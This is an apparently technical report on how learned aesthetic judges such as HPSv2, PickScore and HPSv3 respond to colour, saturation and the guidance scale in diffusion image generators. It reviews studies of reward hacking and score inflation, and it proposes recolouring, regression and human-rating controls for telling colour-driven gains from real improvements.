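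After searching for good settings, the researchers used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for HPSv2 on BrushNet, a hundred times the rate they used for PickScore. If the garish examples came from those runs, stronger training, rather than the judge, may explain some of the difference. The default runs in the table don't have this problem.

The results for FLUX.1 Fill are also less certain than those for BrushNet. Random pairs changed its GPT-4 score by 0.4 points, while PickScore pairs raised it by 0.3 and HPSv2 pairs by 0.8. PickScore pairs produced a gain of 3.3 points on BrushNet.

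GPT-4's judgements of colour are not neutral, because its instructions mention colour harmony and naturalness. It matched volunteers' choices on 86% of 500 pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore, which makes it somewhat more trustworthy than the other judges. However, people in the study did not directly compare images from HPSv2 training with images from PickScore training.

The researchers also increased the number of candidates and the amount of training data. With HPSv2 as the training judge, scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor improved, while GPT-4's score eventually dropped substantially. The researchers suspect that the first four judges share a bias. A preference for vivid colour doesn't easily explain this, since PickScore supposedly gives vivid colour lower scores. Either the four share some other weakness, or PickScore's scores rose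 because other improvements outweighed its response to colour.

The ensemble was the safest choice. It came first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations on BrushNet and 7 of 12 on FLUX.1 Fill, excluding the three text-matching judges, which the researchers considered unreliable as evaluators. These counts favour the ensemble somewhat, because the same judges helped choose its training pairs. When scored by GPT-4, which wasn't one of the nine judges, the ensemble came second in three of four cases and sixth in the other.

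By GPT-4's scores, the ensemble never beat the best single judge, but it came close on both generators and didn't require knowing which judge suited which generator. Averaging can reduce drift because the covariance between an average score and saturation is the average of the judges' covariances. If one judge pushes saturation up and another pushes it down, the effects partly cancel, but any push that all the judges share remains. Averaging ranks, as this ensemble did, should work similarly.

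The direction in which a judge shifts colour may also depend on the optimiser. Measurements of colour after PickScore training, discussed below, agree with the muted look in the inpainting examples. Yet Zhai and colleagues describe DNO's images as drifting towards oversaturation in a set of examples that includes PickScore as a reward. They don't separate the rewards, so this is only a hint. A difference between optimisers would make sense if PickScore responds differently to the strange images that gradient-based optimisation produces than to ordinary ones.

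### When HPSv3 and Gemini disagree

Judges can also disagree when the generator never changes. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, Lim and Gandelsman (2026) trained a language model to choose the settings for two frozen generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev]. The model set the prompt, the negative prompt (a description of what to avoid), the guidance scale or the noise schedule, and could change them during generation. Lim and Gandelsman expected frozen generators to limit reward hacking, since the images can't move far from what the generator normally makes.

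They trained one set of these policies with HPSv3 as the reward. For 240 real user requests, they used HPSv3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to compare the resulting images with those from the default settings. A win rate above 50% means the judge chose the images from the learned settings more often than those from the default settings.

| Generator | Learned setting | HPSv3 win rate | Gemini win rate |
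|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Prompt | 65.4% | 37.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Negative prompt | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Guidance scale | 63.3% | 42.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Noise schedule | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Prompt | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Negative prompt | 42.5% | 65.8% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Guidance scale | 65.0% | 47.4% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Noise schedule | 65.8% | 57.9% |

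Lim and Gandelsman write that HPSv3's win rate rose at Gemini's expense for most settings, but their figures show HPSv3 above 50% and Gemini below 50% in only four of the eight cases, those for the prompt and the guidance scale on both generators. With 240 requests, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the Gemini result for guidance on FLUX.1 [dev] is not clearly below 50%. The results for prompts are much clearer, especially on FLUX.1 [dev], where Gemini preferred the learned prompts only 12.5% of the time.

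They attribute the conflict to HPSv3's weak attention to the prompt. A policy that can rewrite prompts can drop awkward details and add a request for a prettier picture, and HPSv3 will still score the image highly. Freezing the generator doesn't prevent this. In their example, the prompt asked for a black-and-white film look, but HPSv3 gave 10.95 to a colour image and 9.28 to a black-and-white one. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that HPSv3 often overrides requests for unconventional styles.

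One example can't show that the policies made images more colourful in general, and Lim and Gandelsman didn't measure saturation. The learned guidance scale could have affected saturation, since high guidance tends to oversaturate images, but the largest conflict came from the prompts. They also didn't ask people to rate the images from the HPSv3-trained policies. Gemini's verdict is plausible because its instructions covered both the request and the aesthetics, but it comes from only one other judge.

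However, Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, saw less reward hacking with it than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2 when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning for 300 iterations with each judge. The two findings are compatible, because a judge can be harder to hack than others and still fail under stronger optimisation. Lim and Gandelsman trained for up to 1,000 steps and let the policy rewrite the prompt, and for the prompt policies they also cut the KL penalty almost to zero after step 150. Lim and Gandelsman suggest having a vision-language model first check that an image follows the prompt, and using HPSv3 only to compare the aesthetics of images that pass. That would catch a colour picture made for a black-and-white prompt, but it wouldn't stop saturation from drifting when the prompt doesn't mention colour.

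## Does raising the guidance scale alone raise the scores?

Several judges give higher scores to images when a diffusion model's guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image, is raised, even if the colours look plainly overdone. Raising the scale requires no training and no judge. Researchers often use these same judges to show that a new generation method works, so a method can look like an advance when it mostly has the same effect as a higher guidance scale.

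### How guidance works and why it oversaturates

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's network predicts the finished image from the noisy one. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) uses two such predictions, $D_c$ made with the prompt and $D_u$ made without it, and combines them:

$$D_w = D_u + w\,(D_c - D_u)$$

When $w = 1$, the result is the prediction made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) lists a published scale of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

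Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, trace the oversaturation to one part of this push. Writing $\Delta = D_c - D_u$, the formula becomes $D_w = D_c + (w-1)\Delta$. They split $\Delta$ into a part that points the same way as $D_c$ and a part at right angles to it. If the first part is a fraction $p$ of $D_c$, adding it gives

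$$D_c + (w-1)\,p\,D_c = [1 + (w-1)p]\,D_c$$

This multiplies the whole prediction by a constant, which raises contrast and colourfulness together, much like a contrast stretch. If $p$ is 0.02, the multiplier is 1.09 at a scale of 5.5 and 1.28 at a scale of 15, and it is applied at every step. The comparison is loose for generators such as SDXL, which work on a compressed representation instead of pixels, but Sadat and colleagues argue that the same intuition holds.

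*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports a similar effect with autoguidance, a variant that replaces $D_u$ with the prediction of a weaker model. The part parallel to the prediction made up 50–60% of the length of $\Delta$, and images became oversaturated above a scale of about 2. Projecting the update raised this threshold to 2.5–3 but did not eliminate the oversaturation.

### Scores at higher guidance scales

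*Guidance Matters* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested how judges respond to the guidance scale. For SDXL and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score was 31.45 at a scale of 5.5, 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. Most of the rise came between 5.5 and 10, and going from 15 to 20 added only 0.03. The researchers consider the images at the highest scales visibly damaged.

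If these scores already include CLIP's usual factor of 100, the total gain of 1.14 means the pairwise formula predicts that 76% of people would choose the image generated at a guidance scale of 20 over the one at 5.5.

The researchers also plotted average scores from five judges on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. As the guidance scale increased from 5.5 to 20, scores from HPSv2, ImageReward and the text-matching CLIPScore rose, but those from PickScore and the LAION predictor did not follow this pattern.

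The paper's result tables also include plain CFG at other scales, which the researchers ran for comparison with newer methods. The researchers later added HPSv3.

| CFG scale | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | LAION predictor | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | 28.51 | 0.845 | 22.50 | 6.112 | 6.837 |
| 5.98 | 28.68 | 0.884 | 22.56 | 6.126 | 7.341 |
| 7.47 | 28.90 | 0.955 | 22.63 | 6.115 | 7.660 |
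| 8.14 | 28.70 | 0.931 | 22.55 | 6.022 | 7.231 |
| 8.27 | 28.96 | 0.955 | 22.61 | 6.104 | 7.461 |
| 8.91 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 22.64 | 6.103 | 7.612 |
| 13.51 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 22.40 | 6.003 | 7.203 |
| 15.05 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 22.61 | 5.992 | 7.615 |

The runs at 8.14 and 8.27 have almost the same guidance scale, but all five judges scored the first one lower, so something besides the scale must differ between runs. Some runs did use a different sampler, the procedure that carries out the denoising steps. The paper also reports identical averages for Pick-a-Pic and a second set of prompts, HPD, which is presumably a copying error.

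The caption to the curves lists PickScore as an exception, but the discussion names it alongside HPSv2 and ImageReward as "largely affected". The table fits the caption better. PickScore rises a little up to a scale of about 9 and does not rise further. Its rise of 0.14 corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%, compared with 63% for HPSv2's rise of 0.54 over the same range. *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar peak with a different kind of guidance, where PickScore rose and then fell as the strength increased.

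*Guidance Matters* also calls the LAION predictor a fair judge because it is given only the image. Without the prompt, the predictor can't reward better prompt-following, but it can still respond wrongly to colour, so it isn't necessarily fair. Its average score falls by only 0.12, on a scale of about 1 to 10, between guidance scales of 5.5 and 15.05, which is a weak penalty if the images really are badly damaged. The evidence supports only the claim that the predictor's score doesn't rise with the guidance scale.

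### The effective guidance scale

A new guidance method may implicitly raise the guidance scale. *Guidance Matters* detects this by measuring how much of the method's update could have come from plain CFG.

The calculation uses predictions of the noise in the image, written $\epsilon$, for which the CFG formula has the same form. Let $\Delta\epsilon = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u$ be the guidance direction and $\epsilon^*$ the prediction that the new method ends up using. Any such prediction can be written as

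$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_u + \omega_e\,\Delta\epsilon + \epsilon_\perp$$

where $\epsilon_\perp$ is at right angles to $\Delta\epsilon$. Taking the dot product of both sides with $\Delta\epsilon$ removes $\epsilon_\perp$ and leaves the effective guidance scale:

$$\omega_e = \frac{\langle \epsilon^* - \epsilon_u,\ \Delta\epsilon\rangle}{\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2}$$

If $\Delta\epsilon = (2, 0)$ and the method moves the prediction by $(16, 5)$, the effective scale is $32/4 = 8$. Plain CFG at a scale of 8 would reproduce the 16, and the method itself adds the 5.

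Some methods change the partly denoised image directly instead of the noise prediction. For these, the researchers calculate the noise prediction that would have caused the change. They then average $\omega_e$ over all steps and run plain CFG with the guidance scale fixed at that average.

The average guidance scale doesn't show when the guidance was applied, which matters. Backour and colleagues tested a schedule on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that varied the scale from step to step and averaged 7.82. Its FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better), was 20.13. A constant scale of 4.14 scored almost the same, at 20.15, while a constant 11.5 scored 23.26. A CFG run matched to a method by average scale can therefore be more or less heavily guided in practice than the method.

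### Win rates at a matched scale

*Guidance Matters* tested eight methods on SDXL, comparing each with plain CFG at the usual scale of 5.5 and at the method's effective scale. SAG, PAG and SEG blur or disturb the network's attention maps to get a deliberately weak prediction, then push away from it. FreeU amplifies some of the network's internal features, and CFG++ reformulates the guidance step. Z-Sampling alternates between denoising with strong guidance and stepping back towards noise with weak guidance. APG is Sadat and colleagues' remedy for oversaturation. The researchers built the eighth method, TDG, themselves to expose the problem.

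The table gives the share of the 3,200 HPD prompts on which HPSv2 scored the method's image above the CFG image. The last column averages the win rates from HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and the LAION predictor.

| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2, against CFG at 5.5 | HPSv2, matched scale | Five judges, matched scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.41 | 91% | 72% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.08 | 83% | 66% | 53% |
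| SAG | 7.36 | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| SEG | 6.07 | 70% | 66% | 49% |
| PAG | 5.96 | 68% | 65% | 51% |
| TDG | 8.31 | 67% | 47% | 48% |
| FreeU | 7.38 | 63% | 50% | 42% |
| APG | 13.29 | 18% | 19% | 41% |

Every method except APG loses part of its apparent gain. Z-Sampling and CFG++ lose nearly 20 points each, so much of their advantage came from stronger guidance. But both keep a clear lead on HPSv2, as do SAG, SEG and PAG. The paper's conclusion that plain CFG can compete with most of these methods depends on averaging the five judges, and only Z-Sampling stays well above 50% on that average.

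*Images Talk Back* (2026) provides some independent support for the harsher reading, at least for the attention methods. It tested them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with CFG at 7.5, using GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, counts and colours. PAG scored at best 0.681, below the matched reference's 0.689, and SEG only equalled the reference.

Matching the scale can also overstate a method's advantage. By the LAION predictor's scores, Z-Sampling's win rate on HPD rose from 59% to 67% after matching, because plain CFG scored lower at 12.41 than at 5.5. Choosing between the methods requires comparing Z-Sampling with CFG at plain CFG's best scale, which may be neither 5.5 nor 12.41.

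The same difficulty affects comparisons between generators. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models Against Multistep Diffusion* points out that studies of fast one-step generators use mismatched CFG settings, and that CFG can move FID and CLIP-based alignment in opposite directions.

### A method built to exploit the judges

TDG, short for transcendent diffusion guidance, replaces a random half of the words or word fragments in the prompt with blanks. The network makes a third prediction, $\epsilon_w$, from this damaged prompt, and TDG combines all three:

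$$\epsilon^* = \tfrac{1}{2}(\epsilon_u + \epsilon_w) + \omega g\left[\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\,\Delta\epsilon + \frac{1}{\beta+1}\,\Delta\epsilon'\right]$$

Here $\Delta\epsilon'$ is $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_w$, rescaled to the length of $\Delta\epsilon$. The damaged prompt contains nothing that the original lacks. The relevant factor is $g$, which the researchers set to 1.8 for SDXL, raising the nominal scale from 5.5 to 9.9. With $\beta = 2.6$, 72% of the resulting push goes along the ordinary guidance direction.

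The researchers chose $g$ and $\beta$ by searching for the highest HPSv2 win rate against plain CFG. In an appendix, they say that a third prediction widens the search from a line to a plane. HPSv2 scored TDG above CFG at a guidance scale of 5.5 on 62% to 67% of prompts, depending on the prompt set. Against CFG at the matched scale, TDG scored higher on 47% to 50% of prompts.

TDG shows how easily a tuned method can win under the usual comparison. The matched comparison relies on the same judges, so it doesn't prove that TDG's images are no better.

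### APG and the judges that reject it

Adaptive projected guidance (APG) changes CFG in three ways. It removes or shrinks the part of $\Delta$ that points along the prediction, which acts as the multiplier described above. It also caps the length of $\Delta$ and subtracts some of the previous steps' updates, which Sadat and colleagues call reverse momentum.

With SDXL at a scale of 15, APG lowered average HSV saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and RMS contrast from 0.24 to 0.17. On EDM2-S, which generates images by category, saturation was 0.46 with CFG, 0.33 with full APG and 0.37 with APG without the projection, so APG's other two changes caused most of the reduction there.

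*Guidance Matters* compared APG at a scale of 15 with CFG at 5.5. HPSv2 scored APG higher on only 18% to 22% of prompts, compared with 36% to 38% for ImageReward, 45% to 47% for PickScore and 46% to 56% for the LAION predictor. The low HPSv2 result is hard to explain by prompt-following, because CLIPScore rated APG higher on 47% to 50% of prompts and the GenEval scores were almost identical (55.95 for APG and 55.84 for CFG). HPSv2 was evidently responding to how the pictures looked, and reduced colour and contrast are the obvious candidates.

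APG's average HPSv2 score on Pick-a-Pic was 28.70, above CFG's 28.51, even though APG lost on 80% of the prompts. A few very large wins could explain the higher average, but a mix-up between runs seems more likely. APG's win rate was low on all three prompt sets and also on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it was 11% and 16%.

It isn't certain that HPSv2 is wrong about APG. Sadat and colleagues relied on examples, colour measurements and statistical comparisons with real images, and didn't ask people to compare the images. They also counted lower saturation as better, though people like slightly more colour than a photograph contains. The case for APG is strong on EDM2-S, where FID fell from 10.42 to 6.49. On SDXL, where HPSv2 scored it so low, FID fell only from 26.29 to 25.35 and CLIPScore didn't change.

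That comparison also used CFG at 15, while most of the HPSv2 losses in *Guidance Matters* were against CFG at 5.5 or at the effective scale. People may well prefer APG to CFG at 15 and still find it a bit dull beside CFG at 5.5. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) reports more realistic colour after adding APG's projection to another guidance method, but the evidence is again example images.

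### Colour or prompt alignment?

Guidance is meant to make images match their prompts, so a judge that takes the prompt as input should often give a higher score when the guidance scale is raised. *Guidance Matters* attributes the rise to better alignment in one passage and to a bias toward saturated images in another.

Its own data show that alignment does improve. SDXL's GenEval score was 55.84 at a guidance scale of 5.5, and all eight runs of plain CFG at higher scales scored above that, the best at 59.57. On OneIG-Bench, another test of generated images, the alignment score rose from 0.564 at 5.5 to 0.594 at 10. Nearly all of that gain came by a scale of 8. Diversity fell from 0.440 to 0.404 over the same range.

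Scoring one image per prompt largely misses that loss of variety. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) found that stronger guidance usually did better on prompt-following benchmarks with only a few attempts per prompt, but the advantage narrowed and often reversed with more attempts.

To isolate colour, *Guidance Matters* changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs. The HPSv2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. Prompt alignment can't easily explain this, so colour probably also contributes to the rise in scores with guidance. But the paper used a rank correlation, which can hide a peak, like a fitted slope, and people's ratings also rise with saturation up to a point. To support the claim that people like vivid pictures, the paper cites the experiment by Lin and colleagues, which never raised saturation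 above its original level.

In the available comparisons, people also prefer stronger guidance, at least when the starting scale is low. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) reports that users comparing images from an early version of SDXL usually preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also found a preference for stronger guidance when a vision-language model judged images made at scales from 3 to 12.

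Backour and colleagues ran a blind study on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in which 41 people cast 1,458 votes on pairs of images. Images made at a guidance scale of 4.14 had a rating of 1048 on the Elo system used in chess, compared with 985 at 2.4 and 874 at 1.6. These ratings imply that people would choose an image made at 4.14 over one made at 1.6 about 73% of the time.

In that study, the scale of 1.6 had the best FID, 13.40, but people preferred the setting with an FID of 20.15. A worse FID at high guidance is therefore poor evidence that people dislike the images. For the same reason, the better FID that Sadat and colleagues report for APG is poor evidence that people would prefer it.

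The early part of HPSv2's rise may well match what people would choose. At scales of 15 and 20, where the colours become extreme, *Guidance Matters* relies on example images as evidence of damage. The astronaut image's score had nearly stopped rising by then, but it hadn't started to fall.

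## How can one tell whether a score gain comes from colour or contrast?

If a new generator scores higher than the old one and its pictures have visibly different colours, the colours may have caused the higher score, or the same training may have produced both changes. A comparison with plain guidance at a matched scale checks one possible cause of the colour change, but new training data or reinforcement learning can also change colours.

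More generally, a researcher can put the new colours on the old images, put the old colours on the new images, relate score changes to colour changes across prompts, or ask people about the edited pictures.

### Putting the new colours on the old images

A colour-only control tests how much of the gain the colour change produces by itself. The researcher generates old and new images for the same prompts and fits a transform that gives the old images the new colours. The judge then scores the recoloured old images, and the share of the gain that returns is

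$$\frac{s_{\text{recoloured}} - s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}$$

where each $s$ is an average score. This assumes that the transform reproduces the whole colour change and alters nothing else. The share can be negative, if the new colours lower the score and other improvements outweigh them.

A simple transform matches the average colour and the spread of colours. Let $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ be the mean and covariance of the old pixels in CIELAB, and $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ those of the new pixels. Each old pixel $p$ becomes

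$$T(p) = \mu_1 + A\,(p - \mu_0), \qquad \text{with } A\,\Sigma_0 A^\top = \Sigma_1$$

Many matrices $A$ satisfy this condition, and some are useless. For example, if the old and new statistics are identical, $A$ can replace every colour with the one on the opposite side of the average, as in a photographic negative. This preserves the mean and covariance but turns a blue sky orange.

The choice of method therefore affects the result. *Neural Artistic Style and Color Transfer Using Deep Learning* (2025) compared several methods on one picture. Histogram matching came very close to the target colours, while three other methods added pinkish-orange hues absent from the target. The Cholesky and principal-component methods matched the target very poorly, although both are standard ways of solving the equation above. A poor match makes colour look less important than it is, so the researcher should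 choose the method by how well the colours match, before looking at any scores.

Fitting and scoring should also use different prompts. Otherwise a flexible transform can adapt to the particular images it will be tested on.

### The colour-transform test of November 2026

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) used this control on a generator whose colours had changed a lot. It was a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers had trained on PickScore using Flow-GRPO (a variant of GRPO) with a KL penalty. On 2,048 test prompts, its PickScore was 1.560 points higher than the base model's (confidence interval 1.521 to 1.599). By the pairwise formula, this gap predicts that 83% of people would choose the trained model's image.

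Meanwhile, the images kept only 55% of the base model's colour energy. This measure comes from Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGuard*, and uses YCbCr, an encoding that separates brightness from two colour channels:

$$E_{\text{chroma}} = \mathrm{Var}[C_b] + \mathrm{Var}[C_r]$$

Colour energy is a variance, so keeping 55% of it means that colours lie about 74% as far from the image's average colour as before. The measure ignores a uniform tint, so a picture entirely in one shade of orange has no colour energy. A drop can therefore mean greyer colours or a narrower palette. Either would fit the muted look that the inpainting researchers saw after training with PickScore. A version trained without the KL penalty kept only 38% of the colour energy and gained 1.693 points.

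Meral and colleagues then fitted one global colour and tone transform that mapped the base model's images to the trained model's colours. They scored the recoloured base images on validation prompts that were not used for the fit. The transform recovered only 8% of the PickScore gain. If the gain on those prompts was about the same as on the test prompts, this is roughly 0.12 points, which corresponds to a predicted 53% preference for the recoloured image.

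The paper doesn't give the transform's formula, a confidence interval for the 8%, or a measure of how well the colours matched. If the researchers fitted the transform by least squares on corresponding pixels, it would have made the images too grey, because objects rarely sit in the same place in both pictures. With a correlation of 0.5 between corresponding pixels, the recoloured images would have only 37% of the original colour spread instead of 74%.

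Even so, it is plausible that the colour change explains only a small share of the gain. To explain all of it, muted colours alone would have to raise PickScore by about 1.5 points. In Xu's audit, hue rotation and lightness shifts changed PickScore by only about 0.1, though the audit used faces and different edits.

The trained model also scored higher with two other judges, by 0.041 on HPSv2.1 and 0.388 on ImageReward. In the saturation test on 20 photographs, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores usually rose with saturation. If the trained model's colours are greyer, they probably lowered its HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores, and other changes raised them by more.

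### Why a visible colour shift can accompany an unrelated gain

A colour shift is easy to notice because it looks much the same in every picture. Improvements such as a better-drawn hand or a more suitable composition are harder to spot because they differ from prompt to prompt, but they may be what raised the score even when the colour shift is the most visible change.

Meral and colleagues showed in their main experiment that one change to a model can both raise its score and reduce colour. They left the base model's weights unchanged and added a small set of fixed vectors to its internal activations, using the same vectors for every prompt and random seed. They chose the vectors to match the trained model's predictions at each denoising step, without using PickScore. The vectors recovered 90.8% of the trained model's PickScore gain and reduced colour energy to 54%, almost exactly the trained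 model's level.

Adding constant vectors inside the network recovered most of the gain, while a constant change to the finished pixels recovered very little. Later layers combine the added vectors with information about the prompt, so the same vectors can improve a portrait in one way and a landscape in another. When the researchers gave the image part of the trained model the base model's version of the text information, only 24.5% of the gain remained. Much of the gain therefore depends on how the model uses the prompt, which a colour filter can't reproduce.

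Stronger guidance doesn't explain the gain either. Raising the base model's guidance scale from 4.5 to 6 left PickScore unchanged, and raising it to 7.5 lowered the score by 0.05. Random vectors of the same size as the fitted ones lowered PickScore by 4.7 points, so not every disturbance of the network raises the score.

### What a global transform can't test

A global transform computes each pixel's new colour only from its original colour, so two pixels with the same original colour get the same new one. If training makes faces warmer and brick walls greyer, no global transform can reproduce both changes where skin and brick originally shared a colour.

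Colour changes can also depend on the prompt. Suppose training makes night scenes bluer by 10 units of $b^*$ and daylight scenes yellower by 10, and the test has equal numbers of each. The average shift is zero, so a transform that applies only the average shift recovers 0% of the gain, even if the prompt-dependent shifts caused all of it.

Some changes affect both colour and content. If the old model draws a red coat and the new one draws a grey coat, the difference could count as either. Lighting is also ambiguous, since a lamp beside a face changes both the shadows and the colours.

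The 8% figure is therefore an estimate for the average colour and tone shift, and colour in a broader sense could account for more. Separate transforms for each kind of scene, or for people and backgrounds, would capture more of the colour change. But a very flexible transform can also transfer differences in content. If the new picture contains a sunset and the old one doesn't, matching their colours can turn a grey wall in the old picture orange.

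### Putting the old colours on the new images

In a colour-matched control, the researcher gives the new images the colour and contrast statistics of the old ones and scores them again. The part of the gain that disappears depends on the new colours, assuming that the old colours still look natural on the new content. That assumption fails if, for example, the new images show much more sky and matching gives the sky colours that came from buildings.

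The researcher should check how well the colours of a photo edit match those of an expert's version, and *Towards a Multimodal Aesthetic Agent for Photographic Reference Grading* (2026) uses a suitable measure. It divides $a^*$ and $b^*$ into 24 bins each, records the share of pixels in each of the 576 combinations, and then computes the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one histogram into the other. The measure leaves out lightness, so the researcher should check contrast separately.

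The two controls can give very different answers. In this example, all the numbers are invented. An old generator draws people in flat daylight, and a new one draws them by the light of a single lamp, in muted colours. The judge scores all four combinations:

| | Old colours | New colours |
|---|---|---|
| Old pictures | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| New pictures | 21.5 | 22.0 |

The total gain is 1.0. Putting the new colours on the old pictures adds 0.1, so the colour-only control gives a share of 10%. Putting the old colours on the new pictures removes 0.5, so the colour-matched control gives 50%. The difference comes from the interaction between colour and content:

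$$22.0 - 21.5 - 21.1 + 21.0 = 0.4$$

Muted colours suit lamplight and do little for flat daylight. Both shares are correct: the 10% is useful for deciding whether a simple colour filter could replace the new generator, and the 50% for checking whether the new score depends on a particular look. Averaging them to 30% splits the interaction equally, which is only a convention.

Learned judges of text have the same problem. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured how reward models for language models respond to properties such as helpfulness and sentiment. It found that a property's effect on the reward can differ substantially between texts that already have the property and texts that lack it. Meral and colleagues reported only the colour-only control, so the trained images' colours could still affect their score by much more than 8%.

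Preventing the colour change during training avoids the need to edit finished images. Pan and colleagues studied generators that build an image by following a predicted velocity, which gives the direction and size of each denoising step. Reinforcement learning made these velocities 5% to 15% longer. Their method, NormGuard, penalises a velocity only when it is longer than the original model's. In the two setups they measured, training without the penalty raised brightness variance by 24% and 46% and shifted colour energy. The penalty reduced both changes.

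Across seven combinations of generator, training method and judge, training with the NormGuard penalty kept between 91% and 111% of the PickScore or HPSv2 gain achieved without it. The colour and contrast drift that NormGuard removed was therefore mostly unnecessary for the gain. But some drift remained, and shorter velocities also reduce over-sharpening, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

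### Relating score changes to colour changes

A regression needs no edited images. For each prompt $i$, the researcher subtracts the old image's score, chroma, contrast and lightness from the new image's and fits

$$\Delta s_i = \alpha + \beta_C\,\Delta C_i + \beta_K\,\Delta K_i + \beta_L\,\Delta L_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $C$ is average chroma, $K$ is contrast, $L$ is average lightness and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The intercept $\alpha$ estimates the gain on a prompt where none of the three changed. Multiplying each coefficient by the average change in its property gives that property's estimated contribution.

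A regression assumes that nothing else affecting the score changes along with colour. This is often false, as in the earlier example of garden pictures with more flowers. Reber and colleagues describe the same error with text: if the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, a simple comparison mixes the effects of typos and sentiment. A regression can therefore suggest what to test, but it can't replace editing the image.

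Regression also works badly when every image shifts by about the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chroma falls by 8 units on average across 400 prompts, and that unexplained score differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the change in chroma varies by 1 unit between prompts, the margin of error on chroma's contribution is about ±0.8 points. If it varies by 4 units, the margin is about ±0.2 points. Regression is therefore least precise for a model that shifts colour uniformly, which is the case where people most suspect colour.

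A straight-line fit can also miss a peak, where the score rises with colour or contrast and then falls. Adding squared terms helps if the images cover both sides of the peak.

### Asking people about the same pairs

These methods estimate how much of a score gain comes from colour. They can't show whether that gain is justified, so people need to compare the same edited pairs. In the invented example, the new colours raise the new pictures' score by 0.5, which predicts that 62% of people would prefer the new pictures to the same pictures with the old colours. If about 62% do, the gain reflects people's real taste, but if they split evenly, the whole 0.5 is spurious.

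To isolate the effect of colour, people must see each picture beside its recoloured copy. If they compare the old model's picture with the new model's, their choices also reflect every other difference between the two. Screens also differ, so an online study should show every viewer a mix of colour and contrast edits, with the pictures in each pair appearing in both orders.

Meral and colleagues ran a study with 25 raters and 50 prompts that did not include the recoloured images. Raters preferred the pictures made with the fitted vectors to the base model's pictures 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The average PickScore gain of 1.416 predicts a preference of about 80%. A 64% preference corresponds to a gain of only 0.58, so less than half of the score gain matches the raters' choices. The comparison is rough because the study used far fewer prompts than the average score gain was based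 on, and counting ties as half pulls the result towards 50%. The excess could come from colour, from some other feature that PickScore overrates, or from differences between these raters and the people whose choices were used to train PickScore.

A small colour effect also takes many votes to detect. Measuring a 53% preference to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 independent votes, and several votes from one person aren't fully independent. Each comparison in Meral and colleagues' study had about 500 votes, which would have been too few to confirm the 53% preference that the recoloured images' scores predict.

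### When the edit itself changes the score

Clipping affects the two colour controls differently. Muting the colours of old images rarely pushes a pixel outside the range a screen can show. Restoring the old colours to muted images means boosting chroma, by a factor of about 1.35 if the colour spread had shrunk to 74%, and the vivid red pixel from the first section reached its limit at 1.26. Clipping can then lower the score in the colour-matched control alone and be mistaken for an interaction between colour and content. Researchers should report the share of clipped pixels for both controls and repeat the calculation without the worst-affected images.

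File compression can also distort the comparison. JPEG usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, and each new save can lose more detail. If the recoloured images have been saved as JPEGs twice and the originals once, the comparison includes the effect of the extra save. A strong contrast edit also makes existing compression blocks easier to see. The best solution is to keep every version in a lossless format. If the judge's normal pipeline uses JPEG, all versions should go through the same number of saves at the same quality setting.

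Reber and colleagues deal with accidental changes in text by rewriting twice. A language model first reverses the property under study, such as sentiment, and then rewrites the result to change it back. They compare the two rewritten texts because both contain accidental changes such as fixed typos. For images, the equivalent is to compare a recoloured picture with one that has been recoloured and then changed back. This works if the effect of editing damage on the score simply adds to the effect of colour, and if the damage doesn't depend on the direction of the edit, as it does when clipping occurs.

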